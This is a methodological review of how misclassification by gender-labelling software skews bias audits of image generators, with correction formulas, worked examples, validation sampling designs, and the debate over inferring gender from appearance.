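Wrong labels can cancel out. If software labels ten women as men and ten men as women, the totals are still correct. The female share is wrong only when there are more mistakes in one direction than the other, which depends on the software's recall for each gender and on how many women and men are in the images.

Large gaps mostly survive correction, though they often shrink. Small gaps, comparisons between generators and claims about particular jobs are much less safe.

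### From the reported share to the true one

The people whom software labels as women are a mixture of correctly labelled women and mislabelled men, so:

reported female share = true female share × recall for women + (1 − true female share) × (1 − recall for men)

In the test by Lyu and colleagues, Face++ had a recall of 77.06% for women and 98.12% for men. Suppose a generator produces images of 400 women and 600 men. At those rates, Face++ would label about 308 of the women and 11 of the men as women, so the measured share of women would be 32% instead of 40%. The gap between the men's and women's shares would grow from 20 to 36 percentage points.

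An auditor has the reported share and wants the true one. Rearranging the equation gives:

true female share = (reported female share − (1 − recall for men)) / (recall for women + recall for men − 1)

For the Face++ example, this is (0.3195 − 0.0188) / 0.7518, or 40%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The closer the formula's denominator is to zero, the more it magnifies errors in the reported share. With Face++'s recall, an error of one percentage point in the reported share becomes 1.3 points in the corrected one. With CLIP-Uncertain, which recognised only 37% of the women, it becomes about three points, and for DeepFace on the "unhappy" women in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, it would be about ten. If the recalls for women and men add up to exactly 100%, the software is equally likely to label women and men as "woman", and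 no formula can recover the true share.

#### When men are mislabelled

Mislabelled men have the opposite effect. In an invented set of fantasy art, the software labels every woman correctly, but 20% of the men have long hair, and it labels half of those as women. That moves 10% of all the men to the women's count. If the set has 400 women and 600 men, the audit reports 46% women instead of 40%. If the set is evenly split, the audit reports 55% women, a gap that doesn't exist.

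The same program can also understate women in some jobs and overstate them in others. At Face++'s recall, women labeled as men and men labeled as women cancel out when women are about 8% of the people. The count of women is too low above that share and too high below it. If the generator drew only men for a job, the count would show 1.9% women.

The formula covers only people who received a label. People the software skipped, such as the many women for whom BLIP-2 gave no usable answer, need a separate correction.

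### Could wrong labels explain 76.4% men?

Gupta and Brown argue that only consistent classifier error "of an implausible magnitude" could turn an even split into 76.4% men.

DeepFace labelled 23.6% of the pictures as women. If the pictures were evenly split and DeepFace mislabelled no men, its recall for women would have to be about 47% (23.6 / 50). If it also mislabelled some men as women, the required recall would be slightly lower.

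A recall that low is plausible for DeepFace. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, DeepFace correctly labelled 51.1% of the women that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated from prompts with no adjective, and Gupta and Brown tested a version of the same generator. The next table shows what the true female shares would be at different levels of recall, assuming that DeepFace labelled every man correctly.

| Recall for women | All 20 jobs | Ten typically male jobs | Ten typically female jobs |
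|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (as reported) | 24% | 5% | 42% |
| 85% | 28% | 6% | 50% |
| 76.5% | 31% | 6% | 55% |
| 69% | 34% | 7% | 61% |
| 51% | 46% | 9% | 83% |
| 47% | 50% | 10% | 90% |

If the detector recognized 69% of women, roughly DeepFace's recall for "happy" women from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the true female share would be about 34%. The gap from an even split would shrink from 26 points to 16, but men would still be a clear majority.

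Gupta and Brown's spot check found two wrong labels in 50, which is better evidence against an even split than their argument about plausibility. If both errors were women labelled as men, the best estimate of the true female share is about 28%. An error rate of 13%, the highest reasonably compatible with the check, would raise that estimate to only about 37%. This assumes that the sample was random and that DeepFace's labels didn't influence the author who reviewed it. Gupta and Brown don't mention whether that author could see the labels.

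Pictures from two of the same generators, labelled by hand without a classifier, also show mostly men. Averaged over 40 professions, Lyu and colleagues' results are about 88% men for SDXL and 82% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Gupta and Brown's because the two studies used different lists of jobs.

#### The typically female jobs

Gupta and Brown's second main result is much more sensitive to wrong labels. DeepFace labelled 57.6% of the people in typically female jobs as men, a reversal of the stereotype that Gupta and Brown call "statistically overwhelming". Their tiny p-value rules out chance but not labelling errors. If DeepFace's recall for women was below about 85%, most of the people pictured in these jobs were women.

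The spot check can't settle this because only about 25 of the 50 pictures would have shown typically female jobs. If both mismatches were women in those jobs, the error rate there was about 8%, and correcting for that rate would be enough to raise women's share to half.

The results for nurses suggest that DeepFace's recall for women was well below 85%, at least for that job. Lyu and colleagues' annotators saw women in 95% of SDXL's clear pictures of nurses and in all of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's, while DeepFace labelled 60% and 58% of the nurses in Gupta and Brown's pictures as women. If Gupta and Brown's prompts produced the same mix of women and men as Lyu and colleagues' did, DeepFace recognised about 63% of the female nurses from SDXL and 58% of those from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The comparison is rough because Lyu and colleagues had at most 20 pictures of nurses per generator.

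The table also shows why an overall share isn't enough to tell whether a generator follows stereotypes. With a recall of 47%, correcting the labels would eliminate the overall gap, but men would be 90% of the people in typically male jobs and women 90% of those in typically female ones. Job by job, the generators would look more stereotyped than they did before the correction.

Readers can apply a version of this test to any audit that reports mostly men. If the software mislabelled no men, doubling the reported female share gives the recall for women at which the true split would be even. In Balestri's audit, DeepFace labelled 8.0% of GPT Image 1.5's pictures of "an individual" as women, so recall would have to be as low as 16% for the true split to be even. For "a person", the reported share was 36.2%, so a recall of 72% would be enough. DeepFace has done worse than that on some generated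 faces, so wrong labels could explain the gap for "a person", but not the gap for "an individual".

### CLEAM: correcting the count

In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) tested this kind of correction on generated faces. They call their method Classifier Error-Aware Measurement (CLEAM).

The researchers paid people to label about 9,000 faces from each of two generators that don't use prompts, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, to find the true shares of women and men. They also collected labels for about 2,000 Stable Diffusion pictures made from four neutral prompts, all beginning "A photo with the face of". They then drew 30 batches of 400 pictures, ran a classifier on each batch and averaged the shares it labeled female. CLEAM corrects that average with the formula above, using recall measured beforehand on photographs of celebrities.

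The next table gives some of their results. StyleGAN2's faces went through two different classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, and Stable Diffusion's went through CLIP.

| Pictures | Recall for women / men | True female share | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, ResNet-18 | 94.7% / 98.3% | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| StyleGAN2, VGG-16 | 80.1% / 91.9% | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| Stable Diffusion, "an individual" | 99.8% / 97.5% | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
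| Stable Diffusion, "a human being" | 99.8% / 97.5% | 26.2% | 27.7% | 26.3% |
| Stable Diffusion, "one person" | 99.8% / 97.5% | 22.6% | 24.1% | 23.0% |
| Stable Diffusion, "a person" | 99.8% / 97.5% | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% |

Teo and colleagues report errors relative to the true share, so they look larger than they would in percentage points. For "an individual", correction cut the error from 9.14% to 0.05%, but the uncorrected count was only 1.7 points too high. Correction cut the average relative error from 5.75% to 0.44% across the four Stable Diffusion prompts, and from 8.68% to 0.90% for gender on StyleGAN2 across four classifiers.

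#### Why 98.7% accuracy wasn't enough

CLIP's average recall across the two genders was 98.7%, but it still slightly overcounted women in the pictures generated for "an individual". About 81% of those pictures showed men, and CLIP labelled 2.5% of the men as women, which added about two percentage points to the women's share. It labelled almost no women as men, so little offset this increase.

Even a classifier that recognises women and men equally well makes a lopsided generator look slightly more balanced than it is. In another test, Teo and colleagues built sets of real photographs with known proportions and ran a classifier with a recall of 97.6% for women and 97.9% for men. When women were half of the people, the reported share was 50.1%. When women were 90%, the reported share was 88.0%, because there were nine times as many women as men to mislabel.

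#### Intervals that are too narrow

CLEAM's confidence intervals treat recall as exactly known. That is reasonable when researchers have measured it on thousands of pictures, but most audits measure it on far fewer. Suppose an audit of 8,000 pictures reports 32% women, and the researchers estimate Face++'s recall from 100 women and 100 men. The corrected share is 40%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, but ignoring the uncertainty in recall reduces that margin to just over one point.

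The published intervals for Stable Diffusion are also narrower than the number of pictures justifies. For each prompt, the 30 batches add up to 12,000 labels, but the whole Stable Diffusion set has only about 2,000 different pictures. Sampling the same pictures repeatedly is fine for testing whether the formula recovers that set's known share, but it adds no information about what the generator would produce next.

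### Why recall may not transfer

Recall is an average over easy and difficult pictures, so it changes when a new generator, style or prompt changes the mix.

CLIP's accuracy on real photographs carried over well to generated pictures in Teo and colleagues' tests. Its recall for men was 97.5% on the celebrity photographs and 97% to 98% on Stable Diffusion's pictures, depending on the prompt. But the conditions were favourable, because the prompts all asked for a face, the researchers collected only high-quality pictures, and the image generators StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin were both trained on the same collection of celebrity photographs.

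DeepFace's recall for women changed much more, from 51.1% on Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures to 76.5% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's. Gupta and Brown reported 22.7% women for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 29.9% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Correcting each figure with DeepFace's recall on the closest generator gives 44% for the older model and 39% for the newer one, which reverses the order. These aren't good estimates of the true shares, because the recall figures come from front-facing portraits whose prompts specified the gender. But they show that Gupta and Brown's ranking of the generators depends on the untested assumption that DeepFace worked equally well on all four.

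Sometimes the correction gives an impossible result, which means the recall figures don't fit the images. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, the generator SANA drew women in 95.1% of the pictures from neutral prompts. Correcting that with the recall Lyu and colleagues measured for FairFace, 88.3% for women and 98.7% for men, gives 108%. Another generator, Kolors, drew women in 0.3% of its pictures when the prompt was in Chinese, and the same correction gives −1%. It would be better to measure recall again than to round these results to 100% and zero, because the recall figures may also be wrong for generators with less extreme shares, where the corrected result would still look plausible.

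Recall can also vary between jobs within one audit. If the software often mislabels women in surgical caps but rarely mislabels women in suits, correcting every job with the same average recall could fix the overall share of women but leave the shares for surgeons and lawyers wrong.

### How to check the labels

The safest approach is to have people label a random sample of the audit's own pictures from each generator and style. This avoids assuming that recall measured elsewhere still applies. The sample should come from all the pictures, including those the software couldn't label, since leaving those out would hide mistakes like BLIP-2's.

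A simple random sample may contain too few women to estimate their recall precisely. If a generator draws women 10% of the time, a sample of 400 pictures includes only about 40 women, and a recall of 80% would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. Researchers can get a more precise estimate from the same number of pictures by drawing separate random samples from those labelled "woman" and those labelled "man".

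In a hypothetical audit of 8,000 single-person pictures, the software labels 24% of the people as women and 76% as men. Human reviewers then check 200 pictures from each group.

| Software's label | Share of all pictures | People see a woman | People see a man | People can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 24% | 190 | 4 | 6 |
| Man | 76% | 20 | 170 | 10 |

Women are 95% of the first sample and 10% of the second. Weighting these by the size of each group gives 0.24 × 0.95 + 0.76 × 0.10, so about 30% of all the pictures show women. The same calculation gives 65% men and 5% unclear. Among the people whose gender is clear, 32% are women, not 24%. This method never divides by a number close to zero, so it avoids the instability of the correction formula.

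Recall, calculated from the same table, is 75% for women and 99% for men. Researchers should report both figures, because overall agreement can hide a large error in the count. Suppose women are 30% of the people and 7% of all the labels are wrong. The software would report 23% women if all the mistakes were on women, and 37% if they were all on men. Saeed and colleagues checked 500 pictures, ten times as many as Gupta and Brown, but they give only the overall agreement, which was above 93% when all three of their models chose the same label.

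#### Who labels the sample, and when to use "unclear"

A label should count as correct if it matches the gender viewers see. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) notes that a generated person has no gender identity for viewers to get wrong. Using the gender named in the prompt takes less work, but it mixes the classifier's mistakes with the generator's.

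At least two people, and preferably three, should label each picture without seeing the software's label or one another's answers. For *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images*, three researchers independently labelled every picture male, female or unknown. Pictures the labellers can't agree on should stay in the sample as "unclear".

The software should have an "unclear" label too. Teo and colleagues show how to extend CLEAM to three labels. Researchers then need nine rates instead of two recall figures, one for each combination of true category and assigned label, and they solve three equations together. With the sampling method above, they only need to check a third group of pictures. With either method, they should also report how far the unclear cases could move the result. In the invented audit, women would be 30% of everyone if all the unclear people were men,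 and 35% if they were all women.

#### Putting label error into the interval

The final interval has to account for random variation in both the audit and the human check. Researchers can do this by resampling the 8,000 pictures and the two checked samples, recalculating the female share each time, and taking the middle 95% of the results. If some pictures show several people, researchers should resample whole pictures rather than individual people.

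For the invented audit, the interval that accounts for wrong labels is about 28% to 35%. The usual calculation ignores them and gives 23% to 25%. Generating more pictures would narrow that interval without correcting the error.

Checking 400 pictures in each of three styles from each of five generators would mean labelling 6,000 pictures, as many as Lyu and colleagues' two annotators labelled. That is a lot of work, but 6,000 is a small fraction of the 3.2 million pictures in the largest audit. Researchers who can't label that many could test fewer styles and limit their conclusions to those.

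## Should software assign gender from appearance at all?

Checking labels against human viewers' judgments assumes that the gender people see is correct. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, rejects that assumption for photographs of real people. In Keyes's view, a person's own knowledge determines their gender, so software that reads gender from a face is assigning a gender rather than recognising one, no matter how often its labels match a viewer's.

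Keyes read 58 papers on automatic gender recognition, published from 1995 to 2017 in seven leading journals and conferences. Of these, 55 treated gender as binary, 42 as fixed for life and 35 as visible in the body. In one paper, the researchers wrote of a picture tagged as female, "we suspect it is a man in a wig!" Keyes notes that they didn't consider whether the person might be transgender.

Keyes's count of papers that treat gender as binary is the easiest of the figures to dispute. Keyes counted a paper as binary if its pictures carried only two labels and the researchers didn't comment on that, which may reflect the data they had rather than what they believed. Either way, the software gives each person it labels one of only two genders.

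Adding transgender people to the training photographs wouldn't answer the objection. Keyes calls a trans-inclusive version "a contradiction in terms". Keyes acknowledges that researchers have built systems trained this way, but those systems still assign gender from a fixed list of categories, based on appearance rather than the person's own account.

### How often the labels contradict people

Scheuerman and colleagues measured part of this problem using 350 Instagram portraits for each of seven gender hashtags. The table shows how often four commercial services returned the matching label, counting "male" as correct for trans men and "female" as correct for trans women.

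| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The services mislabelled about 30% of the portraits tagged #transman and 13% of those tagged #transwoman, but only about 2% of portraits with other binary hashtags. These aren't error rates for all transgender people, because many trans men use #man and may look different on average from those who choose #transman. The services also date from 2019.

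The zeros in the last row follow from the software's design. The services could answer only "male" or "female", so the researchers knew without testing that every answer for these 1,050 portraits would be wrong. One person had written in capitals that nobody should call them "girl" or "she", but every service labelled them female.

### The auditors' reply

Girrbach and colleagues agree that people in real photographs should state their own gender. They consider labeling gender from appearance more acceptable in generated images because there is no real person to misidentify. Their audit therefore has no equivalent of the 30% error rate for trans men.

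Auditors also have a reason to care what gender viewers see in an image. In the experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues, the gender of six generated faces, none of which depicted a real person, changed people's estimates of how many men work in a profession.

Viewers don't always see the same gender in the same face. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), participants rated how feminine and how masculine they found faces designed to look male, female or neutral. Some found the "male" face relatively feminine, and participants variously saw the "neutral" face as male, female or neither. The researchers based their analysis on each participant's ratings instead of the intended gender. An audit that gives each figure a single label hides such disagreement.

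The reply justifies using the software to estimate what most viewers would see in a generated picture, but it doesn't justify using it on real people. It also leaves two other parts of the objection unanswered.

#### What the labels can teach

Suppose a company adjusts its image generator until a classifier counts half of the engineers as women. If the classifier mistakes short-haired women for men, images of them don't count toward the target, and the easiest way to reach it is to generate women with long hair and make-up. Long-haired men could also be counted as women. The count would look balanced even though the generator produced a narrower range of women. This is a prediction, but it assumes only the hair-related errors that researchers have already found.

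Software can also assign these labels to real people. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled about 200 million human figures in a collection of web pictures. They asked three vision-language models to label a sample, kept mostly pictures on which all three agreed, and trained a new classifier on those. If all three models treat long hair as a sign of a woman, the new classifier will probably learn to do the same.

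Two people then checked 648 of the results. They found no cases where the classifier confused women with men, but it sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden. The researchers acknowledge that labelling on this scale can make social norms look like objective data. They share the gender labels and the classifier only on request. Most of the pictures presumably show real people, so the reply about generated figures doesn't apply to them.

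#### People who fit neither label

Software that labels everyone a woman or a man has no category for people whom viewers see as neither. In a hypothetical set of 100 portraits, viewers see 45 women, 45 men and ten people whose gender they can't agree on. The software must label each of those ten a woman or a man, so even if it makes no other mistakes, the audit could report anything from 45% to 55% women, and its results would not show the ten as a separate group.

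An "unclear" label helps only if researchers report how many people receive it, and it still groups androgynous people with people whose pictures are blurred. Lyu and colleagues gave their human annotators a separate "Others" category for cases such as non-binary gender. The men, women and unusable pictures in their results add up to all 6,000 pictures, so either nobody ended up in that category or the researchers merged it with the unusable pictures. The rules for unusable pictures could also have removed androgynous people before anyone counted them.

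### 332 boxes out of 5.7 million

Girrbach and colleagues' classifier had a "nonbinary" label but applied it to only 332 of 5,675,715 boxes, or about one in 17,000. The generators may almost never draw people who look neither clearly female nor clearly male, or the classifier may almost never apply the label, whatever the picture shows.

The number alone can't separate the two, because it depends on both the share of such people and the classifier's recall for them. If the classifier never used the label wrongly, the same 332 boxes would fit any of these cases:

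| Recall for "nonbinary" | Boxes that should have had the label | Share of all boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 664 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 33,200 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 332,000 | 5.8% |

Girrbach and colleagues don't report recall for this label, which wasn't an option when they validated the classifier. They found no evidence of nonbinary people in the unclear pictures they inspected, but that sample excluded any androgynous people whom the classifier confidently labelled as women or men.

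Letting a model write free-form descriptions may not help. In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues used a captioning program to describe generated pictures of people in 146 jobs. Almost 98% of the captions contained a gendered word such as "man" or "woman", and none contained "non-binary". The same two explanations apply to this result.

One way to separate these explanations would be to test the classifier on pictures from prompts that ask for nonbinary people. Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023), in *Stereotypes and Smut*, studied such pictures from three early generators. The pictures of transgender people often combined features such as a beard and long hair, and 28% of those for nonbinary terms contained text or symbols. If the classifier labelled nearly all such figures as women or men, the absence of "nonbinary" labels on neutral prompts would mean little. If it often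 used "nonbinary", the 332 boxes would be better evidence that nonbinary people are missing from the pictures.

Even that test would only measure whether the classifier recognises the generator's stereotype of nonbinary people, because "nonbinary" describes an identity and nonbinary people have no single look. It would be more useful to ask several people whether a figure looks like a woman, a man, both or neither.

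*Beyond the Prompt* provides some evidence from human reviewers that suggests androgynous figures are missing from the pictures themselves, since it found none among its images of hospital staff. But the reviewers were sorting pictures into male and female, and hospital portraits may be unusually conventional.

### Comparing pictures with other pictures

Luccioni and colleagues also developed a way to study gender without labelling anyone. They first used Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2 to generate portraits of people at work. The prompts combined each of 17 ethnicity phrases with each of four gender phrases ("woman", "man", "non-binary person" and just "person"). The 68 prompts produced 2,040 pictures, ten per prompt from each generator.

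BLIP, a question-answering model, turned each picture into a list of numbers, and people who looked alike got similar lists. Another program sorted the lists into 24 clusters without using the prompts. The researchers checked which prompt words had produced the pictures in each cluster. One cluster came mainly from prompts for white men or for people of unspecified gender, and another from prompts for white women and white non-binary people.

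Finally, they generated portraits for 146 jobs without mentioning gender and matched each portrait to a cluster. The table groups the jobs by the share of American workers in each job who are women. For each generator, it gives the percentage of portraits that fell into clusters where "woman" was one of the two most common gender phrases.

| Jobs | Women in workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
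|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth with fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Fifth with most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Newer generators have since replaced all three, but the result shows that the method can detect large differences. The result also agrees with a simpler measure. The generators' columns average 39%, 34% and 18%, and among the captions that mentioned gender, 38%, 33% and 20% mentioned women.

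The percentages still aren't shares of women, because the clusters mix pictures from prompts with different gender phrases. A portrait of a short-haired female engineer might land in a cluster that came mostly from prompts for men. The method avoids a gender classifier, but it uses how the generator depicts women as the reference. Each picture also goes into one cluster as a whole, so a portrait of two women and a man can't be counted as three people.

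One advantage of the clusters is that they can pick up something other than women and men. About 1.3% of the job portraits fell into a cluster that came mainly from prompts for non-binary people. This means only that those portraits resembled what the generators produce when prompted for a non-binary person. The 1.3% is over 200 times the share of boxes that Girrbach and colleagues' classifier labelled "nonbinary", although the generators were different.

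Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, used a simpler version with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 50 front-facing photos each of "a person", a man, a woman and "a person of nonbinary gender", then used CLIP to compare every "person" image with every image in the other three sets. The average similarity was 0.64 for men, 0.59 for women and 0.41 for nonbinary people.

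"A person" was therefore closest to a man, but a similarity of 0.64 doesn't mean 64% of the pictures showed men. The same averages could come from a mixture of typical men and women or from 50 fairly androgynous people. Similarity can also depend on things other than the person. If the nonbinary pictures contained flags or symbols, as some in Ungless and colleagues' study did, those alone could lower their score.

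### Counting suits and dresses

Keyes advises designers to ask what they are using gender to stand in for, and to measure that directly if they can. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, do something similar by counting clothes. They chose 15 visible items, including suits, ties, dresses, skirts and boots, and 16 situations, such as riding a bike. For each situation, they asked three generators for five pictures of "a woman" and five of "a man". Three people answered questions about each picture, such as "Do you see a person in a dress?", and the majority answer counted.

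For each item, the researchers subtracted its frequency in the men's pictures from its frequency in the women's. Their overall score ignores minus signs and averages the 15 differences:

score = (abs(w₁ − m₁) + abs(w₂ − m₂) + … + abs(w₁₅ − m₁₅)) / 15

Here w is the share of the women's pictures that contain an item, and m is the share of the men's pictures that do. A score of 0 means every item was equally common in both sets.

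Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.07, DALL-E 2 scored 0.05 and CogView2 scored 0.02. Dresses and skirts were more common in the women's pictures, and suits, shirts and slacks in the men's. CogView2's low score is weak evidence of equal treatment, because its pictures contained fewer of the items overall. With 80 pictures for each gender, chance alone could also produce a score of up to about 0.03.

The researchers then named the clothes in the prompt, and all three generators failed to associate dresses with men. A count of women and men can't show that a generator has trouble drawing something even when the prompt asks for it.

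The main test can't show which gender appears by default, since every prompt named one. Zhang and colleagues tried a neutral prompt in a small case study of lawyers, with 20 Stable Diffusion pictures per prompt. They counted suits, shirts, ties and glasses. Pictures of "a lawyer" differed from those of "a male lawyer" by 0.13 and from those of "a female lawyer" by 0.35. With so few pictures, two sets made from the same prompt could differ by about 0.13 by chance, so on these four items the pictures of "a lawyer" were hard to tell apart from the male ones.

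Comparing images from prompts that specify a gender with images from prompts that don't doesn't reveal how many people in the second group look like men. Suppose 90% of a generator's lawyers wear ties when the prompt asks for men, 10% when it asks for women, and 70% when it doesn't specify a gender. If men and women wear ties at the same rates in the unspecified images as in the others, 75% of the unspecified lawyers are men. But the 70% would also fit an even split in which 90% of the men and half of the women wear ties. Someone would have to judge the gender of each unspecified lawyer to find out which it was.

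Counting clothes doesn't stop readers from thinking about gender either. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), people rated physical attributes and associated 53% of them significantly more with one gender than with the others. Many readers who learn that 70% of the lawyers wore ties will probably conclude that most of the lawyers were men, although the count doesn't establish that.
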